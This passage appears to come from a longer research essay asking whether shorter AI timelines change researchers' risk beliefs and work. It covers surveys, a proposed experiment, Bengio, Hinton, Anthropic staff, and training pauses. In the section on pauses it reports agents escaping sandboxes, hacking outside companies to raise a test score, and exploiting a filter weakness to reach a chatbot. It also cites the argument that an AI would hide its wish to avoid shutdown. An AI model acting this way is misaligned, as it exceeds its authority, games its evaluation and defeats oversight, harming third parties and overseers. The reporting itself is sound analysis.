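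Here too, it is unclear whether reading about the arguments makes researchers more worried or whether already worried researchers are more likely to read about them.

Field also ran a small experiment, the nearest thing to a randomised test of how timelines affect AI experts' views. Each participant rated nine statements, including the one about distance, read one of four randomly assigned passages, and then rated the statements again. One passage came from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a vivid near-future scenario. The others were Russell's argument, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a magazine article that did not mention AGI or extinction.

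Participants became slightly more concerned, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the near-future scenario had much the same effect as the magazine article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, comparing two passages would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading helps, but probably not enough to detect the small effects that such messages have on the public. The passages also differed in author, tone and subject, so even a clear result could not have isolated the effect of the time frame.

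Participants' comments suggest one reason the scenario didn't persuade them. One complained that it extrapolated naively from a graph, and another compared it to old predictions that computers would match the human brain once they had enough transistors. Because these experts rejected the forecast, we can learn little from their reactions about how they would respond to a date they believed.

### Shorter timelines and higher estimates in 2026

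Experts who expect advanced AI soon tend to think it is more dangerous. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers working on existential risk answered a survey before a summit. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The typical respondent to the 2023 author survey gave a later date and a much lower risk.

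People choose to lead such work because they think the risk is high, so the difference between the two groups is weak evidence about the effect of timelines. A more useful comparison is within the group of 59, where people with shorter timelines gave higher estimates of the risk. The correlation between the expected date and the risk was −0.25, which means that a person whose date is one standard deviation later than average would put the risk about 6 points lower. With so few people, the confidence interval just includes zero.

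Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned towards giving more resources to preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards giving less. But they were answering for the whole community, not describing their own plans. Someone who thinks AI is improving very quickly also has reason to expect both that AGI will arrive early and that people will lose control of it, even if the date itself doesn't affect how they judge the danger.

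The difference is much larger when experts consider more than one pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times higher for rapid progress than for slow progress. Differences between people can't explain this, because the same people judged both scenarios. However, as well as an earlier date, rapid progress means more powerful systems by any given year and less time to learn how to control them, and both are good reasons for a higher estimate.

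Faster progress raised these experts' estimates considerably, but authors' estimates hardly changed as their timelines shortened by 13 years. This is probably partly because the panel's two scenarios differ more than the 2022 and 2023 forecasts do. The panel also saw both scenarios together, which made the contrast hard to miss, while each author gave a single estimate with nothing to compare it with. An author who wrote 5% in 2023 may never have considered whether that figure should be higher than the one they would have given in 2022.

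If that is right, researchers may accept that a shorter timeline means more danger without updating their own risk estimates. A questionnaire could prompt them to update by asking about shorter and longer timelines together, but their answers would show what they think after comparing the two, not what usually guides their work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could help answer this, because the institute questions the same people repeatedly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, and superforecasters expected it in 2047. AGI here meant AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a reasonable cost. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists.

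The panel had also forecast AI's overall impact by 2040 nine months earlier, using a scale on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast. An expert's expectations of AI may therefore change only modestly during nine months of fast progress. These forecasts covered AI's impact rather than its danger. The institute could see whether timelines and estimates of catastrophic risk change together by regularly asking each member for both.

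Surveys that use different time frames are easy to misread. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over five years. For 18 of the 24 risks, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% if organisations and governments took no further measures. That is higher than the 5% that authors gave for extinction at any time, but the difference doesn't show that a short time frame makes experts more alarmed, because the two figures measure different outcomes. A catastrophe in the five-year study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, and many events could cost $100 billion without threatening humanity's survival.

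### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have randomly assigned AI experts different timelines and then measured how dangerous they think AI is or what they plan to work on. Menon and Zhang ran a similar experiment with the public, but about jobs. A study of experts would need to avoid two problems that spoil the existing evidence: a shorter period logically contains less risk, and experts may not believe an early date.

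The experimenter could avoid both problems by asking researchers to imagine that HLMI arrives in a given year. Half of them, chosen at random, would imagine that it arrives in 2030, and the other half that it arrives in 2050. Both groups would then estimate the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI within ten years of HLMI's arrival. The period would be the same length for both groups, and nobody would have to believe the date they were given.

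Researchers might still give a higher estimate for 2030 because it leaves less time to prepare. The experimenter could therefore ask half of each group to assume that safety methods will be equally advanced whichever year HLMI arrives. If the earlier date raised estimates only among people not asked to assume this, those people would be reasoning about preparation. If it raised estimates equally in both halves, the nearness of the date would be a more likely explanation.

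Imagining a date for two minutes is unlikely to change anyone's work. To test whether timelines affect researchers' work, an experimenter would have to change what they actually expect. The experimenter could do this truthfully by showing some of them the safety leaders' forecast of 2033 and others the institute panel's forecast of 2050, each with the reasons behind it. The experimenter should ask for participants' own timelines before and after, because the study can't show the effect of a shorter timeline if these don't change, and should measure fear separately from estimated risk. A year or two later, the experimenter could look up participants' papers, grants and jobs, which would be more reliable than asking them whether they had changed anything.

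Such a study would have to be large. Suppose an earlier date has the same small effect on researchers' intentions as messages about near consequences have in health research (d of about 0.14). The study would need about 800 researchers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An equally large effect on behavior would raise the share who take a new action from 15%, the figure in Vael Gates's follow-up, to about 18.5%. For the same chance of detecting that increase, the study would need about 1,800 in each group. At a 15% response rate, the experimenter would have to invite about 24,000 researchers, more than the 18,459 whom Grace and colleagues reached in 2023.

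The question about an imagined date is much more practical. It would add about a minute to the next survey of AI authors, and a few thousand answers would be enough to show whether an earlier date changes how dangerous researchers think AI is, though not whether they would act on that judgment.

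## What researchers did as their timelines shortened

Many AI researchers shortened their timelines after chatbots improved in late 2022. Two of the best known, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, changed their work within months and have explained why. Other researchers think AI could kill everyone within years but still work at the companies building it.

### Yoshua Bengio

In the summer of 2023, Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on AI risk. At the time, he understood the argument intellectually but had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally" for himself and his career. He was glad that other people studied AI safety, and he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately.

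Bengio's reasons for carrying on fit several explanations. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, so the danger seemed relevant only to a distant future. Psychological distance or ordinary discounting could produce that attitude. He also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety methods for it. Toby Ord calls this problem nearsightedness, and it is a sound reason to wait if the expectation is right. The systems in Bengio's own lab were so incompetent that he found it difficult "to feel a threat", which fits the research on affect. He still believed that AI was on a good course overall, so the risk may never have been a working belief. He also admits to "somehow looking the other way", which sounds like motivated reasoning.

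When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and reasoned noticeably better, although he suspected that its makers had mostly added computing power and data. He had also spent more than two years on a training method that might supply the reasoning chatbots still lacked. He therefore cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

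Bengio shortened his timeline after he saw machines overcome an obstacle he had expected to last. The shorter timeline removed his best reason for waiting to work on safety. If human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away, it would probably resemble systems he already understood, so safety work on those systems would be more likely to apply to it.

Bengio says his worry grew gradually through the winter and spring. He signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about AI safety, and then concluded that nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable. He seems to have done much of his learning after he became worried, whereas Vael Gates's interested interviewees mostly wanted to learn more first. He also came to fear that people would use AI to attack democracy or public safety, which wouldn't require human-level AI.

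Bengio also writes that his 20-month-old grandchild was "very present" in his thoughts, and that on some days he wished he could brush the frightening possibilities away. The child was about a year old when ChatGPT appeared and will still be under 40 in 2060, so even a catastrophe decades away would have threatened the child. Yet Bengio's love for the child had not been enough to change his work. Perhaps the danger had to seem close before he could fear it. Or the evidence may have convinced him first, and only then did he think about what it meant for his family.

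In June 2025 Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI meant to explain and predict rather than pursue goals of its own. He had already acted on his changed views by moving his own research towards safety.

### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, the same range as Bengio's, though he had little confidence in it.

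Hinton had long assumed that making computer models more like the brain would improve them, but he now also suspected that digital systems could learn better than brains do. As Bengio summarises it, Hinton argued in a talk that May that people exchange about 39 bits of information a second when they speak, while computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster. A group of machines can therefore learn from far more data than any person could. If that is right, a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass humans. Somebody who accepts this has reason to worry more even if their timeline stays the same.

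Hinton's feelings and circumstances also matter. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. He told *MIT Technology Review* that he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering lots of details. He was near retirement, so he probably gave up much less by leaving Google than a younger colleague would have. He then turned to warning the public, which didn't require him to learn a new field. A doctoral student with the same beliefs would have had more to lose and a much smaller audience.

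For both men, the expected date, the evidence and their feelings all changed within about six months. Both were also famous enough to act on their new views with little risk to their careers. Their stories therefore fit every explanation for the gap and can't show which change was decisive.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Bengio and Hinton, offers a rough comparison. He was about as eminent and saw the same chatbots but dismissed the danger, so eminence and seeing good chatbots are evidently not enough to change a researcher's mind. LeCun thought that language models were a poor route to human-level AI and that engineers would be able to build advanced AI safely. He disagreed with them about both the date and the danger, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two disagreements.

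### Expecting catastrophe and staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, thinking too abstractly might explain inaction at OpenAI, but it can't explain much of the inaction at Anthropic.

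Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by leaving. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. Although he still had shares in OpenAI, his resignation is much better evidence of a belief that guides his actions than a number given in a survey.

Two colleagues publicly agreed with him and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him admitting that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a thread on X that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years". He added that more senior employees are generally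 more concerned.

Some estimates are much higher. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who thinks such fears exaggerated, cites a news report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years, if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown intervenes. Spread evenly, a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, and a 70% risk over three years is about 33% a year:

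1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.01

1 − 0.3^(1/3) ≈ 0.33

Ordinary long-term plans still make sense at 1% a year, but much less at 33%, unless the person expects the slowdown to happen.

Hubinger gave little explanation for staying beyond his belief that Anthropic "is trying its best". Marks said he does safety research there because he hopes it will make extinction less likely. But he said AI developers in general continue because of commercial incentives and the belief that they are racing against less responsible companies.

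Hubinger and Marks are poor examples of the belief-action gap, because they think the danger is serious and work on it full time. People can reasonably dispute whether a company racing to build the technology is the right place for that work, but that is a dispute about how to help. Coxon's research made models more capable, so he couldn't defend his job in the same way. The most informative cases would be people who share Coxon's beliefs and still do research like his. Marks's account suggests there are many, but few seem to have explained publicly why they stay.

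Joe Carlsmith is unusually open about having mixed motives. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he says everyone who works at Anthropic should face the serious chance that the company will help cause human extinction. In the discussion below the post, he explains why he plans to accept Anthropic shares for now. He might donate some of the money, but he also mentions security, freedom, helping his family and perhaps having children, and says he gives weight to both the altruistic and the personal reasons.

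Carlsmith also describes a dinner with colleagues at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, who were deciding on a global health grant and felt the weight of choosing which children would live. The dinner reminded him that, in his own work on very large risks, "it's easy to lose emotional contact with the stakes". Yet he had worked on those risks for years. A researcher can evidently act on a danger without constantly dreading it, which counts against the view that a lack of dread explains inaction.

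Some people who fear AI join the companies building it. The day after Coxon resigned, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his warning that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it and "most people could die". Coxon and Christiano seem to hold similar beliefs about the danger, so a count of resignations would miss people like Christiano who join a company instead of leaving one.

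### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They call it "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center also objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November.

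The signatories are accusing a company, rather than a person, of failing to act on what it professes. They disagree about how dangerous AI is. Max Tegmark, who campaigns against the risk of extinction, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many people expect a catastrophe soon. Most signatories also don't work at the company and gave up nothing by signing.

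Anthropic generally holds that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone, because others would carry on. In June 2026 it became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These positions are consistent. But without a commitment to stop under stated conditions, outsiders have less reason to trust that Anthropic would ever stop, and no promise to hold it to.

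The accusation about branding also casts doubt on what Anthropic's employees say they believe, because they have a commercial reason to sound worried if a reputation for safety is worth money. But Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers often sound calmer in the press than in private, which suggests they aren't exaggerating their worry in public. He had left Anthropic and given up his claim to its shares, so he had little reason to help its reputation. Still, he is one witness, and he worked there for only four months.

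Safety researchers who stay may strengthen that reputation, whatever their motives. Carlsmith worried that by joining Anthropic he would seem to endorse it more than he did, and he published his doubts partly to prevent this. A researcher at the company could reduce the danger by finding a better way to align models, but could also increase it by making a reckless project look responsible. Nobody seems to have measured either effect, so whether safety work at an AI company counts as acting on the risk is largely a matter of judgment.

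### Pauses after an accident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, apparently to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", and Axios reports that the company paused training in response. He had known the arguments about losing control of AI for years, but a real accident seems to have affected him as the arguments had not. This fits Elke Weber's claim that people worry more about risks they have experienced than about risks described to them.

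OpenAI stopped training again after a less serious incident on 20 September, described in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today). An agent in training was supposed to look up information. After failing to reach search engines directly, it used a weakness in how OpenAI filtered requests to the internet's address system to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

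The company paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, but kept ChatGPT running for the public. The agent's training had already penalised such escapes. The company blocked the route the agent had used and abandoned that training run. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty).

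OpenAI didn't need a shorter timeline to do any of this. The accident exposed a particular fault, and the company had the authority to stop and a good idea of what to repair. Russell's argument gives a researcher no particular fault to fix and no obvious way to fix it. The episode supports the suggestion that people need concrete detail more than an early date. Fear is a less convincing explanation for the September pause, because OpenAI considered the incident less serious than earlier ones.

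OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and another break-in at somebody else's company could have cost it far more than the pause did. The company didn't abandon its larger plans. Nolan reports that on 28 August, between the July incident and the September pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. An 11-day pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by less than a day, if Eli Lifland's estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay is scaled down proportionally.

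Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has said he would wait for something concrete too. In an interview quoted below Carlsmith's post, he says he wouldn't choose in advance a level of capability at which to stop. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed clear signs of wanting to, he would want no part in developing it. In less clear cases, he would ask whether a pause would persuade governments and other companies to act or just make people laugh. This policy is defensible if an AI shows clear signs before it can do irreversible damage. Russell's argument gives a reason to doubt that it would, because a capable system that wants to avoid being switched off would have an incentive to hide those signs.

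### How many researchers moved?

Nobody seems to have published a count of researchers who moved into safety because their timelines shortened. The closest figure comes from Beijing Business Today, which reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers into its safety and reliability teams after its own models broke out of test environments. But the company moved them in response to accidents, not because the engineers' timelines had shortened, and making a product reliable may do little to prevent extinction.

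A count of safety researchers wouldn't show whether researchers acted on their shorter timelines either. If the number of safety researchers doubled while the whole field doubled, a researcher would be no more likely to choose safety than before. More funding could also attract people whose beliefs hadn't changed.

Interviews with people who switched would be even less useful than they seem. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 researchers shortened their timelines after ChatGPT. The table compares a world where shorter timelines have no effect on a researcher's chance of switching with one where they triple it.

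| | Shorter timelines have no effect | Shorter timelines triple switching |
|---|---|---|
| Switched, out of the 900 with shorter timelines | 18 (2%) | 27 (3%) |
| Switched, out of the 100 with unchanged timelines | 2 (2%) | 1 (1%) |
| Share of switchers with shorter timelines | 90% | 96% |

An interviewer who met only the researchers who switched would hear almost the same story in both worlds. Telling the two worlds apart requires also counting the researchers who stayed. Bengio and Hinton are an extreme case of this problem, since journalists and researchers know their stories because they changed course so publicly.

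The July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow AI development provides a better group to follow. Hundreds of employees, nearly half of them from Anthropic, signed it under their own names before anybody knew who would later change jobs. A researcher could look up where they work a year or two later and compare them with colleagues in similar roles who did not sign. Signing doesn't necessarily mean having a short timeline, so the researcher would also have to ask both groups when they expect advanced AI.

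People's own explanations are unreliable for a different reason, which is that someone who has changed their mind can easily come to see an honest mistake as avoidance. If asked in 2021 why he didn't work on safety, Bengio would probably have said that human-level AI was far away and would look nothing like existing systems. In 2023 he described the same period partly as a time of looking away. He may have understood himself better by then, but he also warns that biases probably still affect his thinking. An interview recorded before he changed his mind would show which reasons he gave at the time, though not whether they were the real ones.
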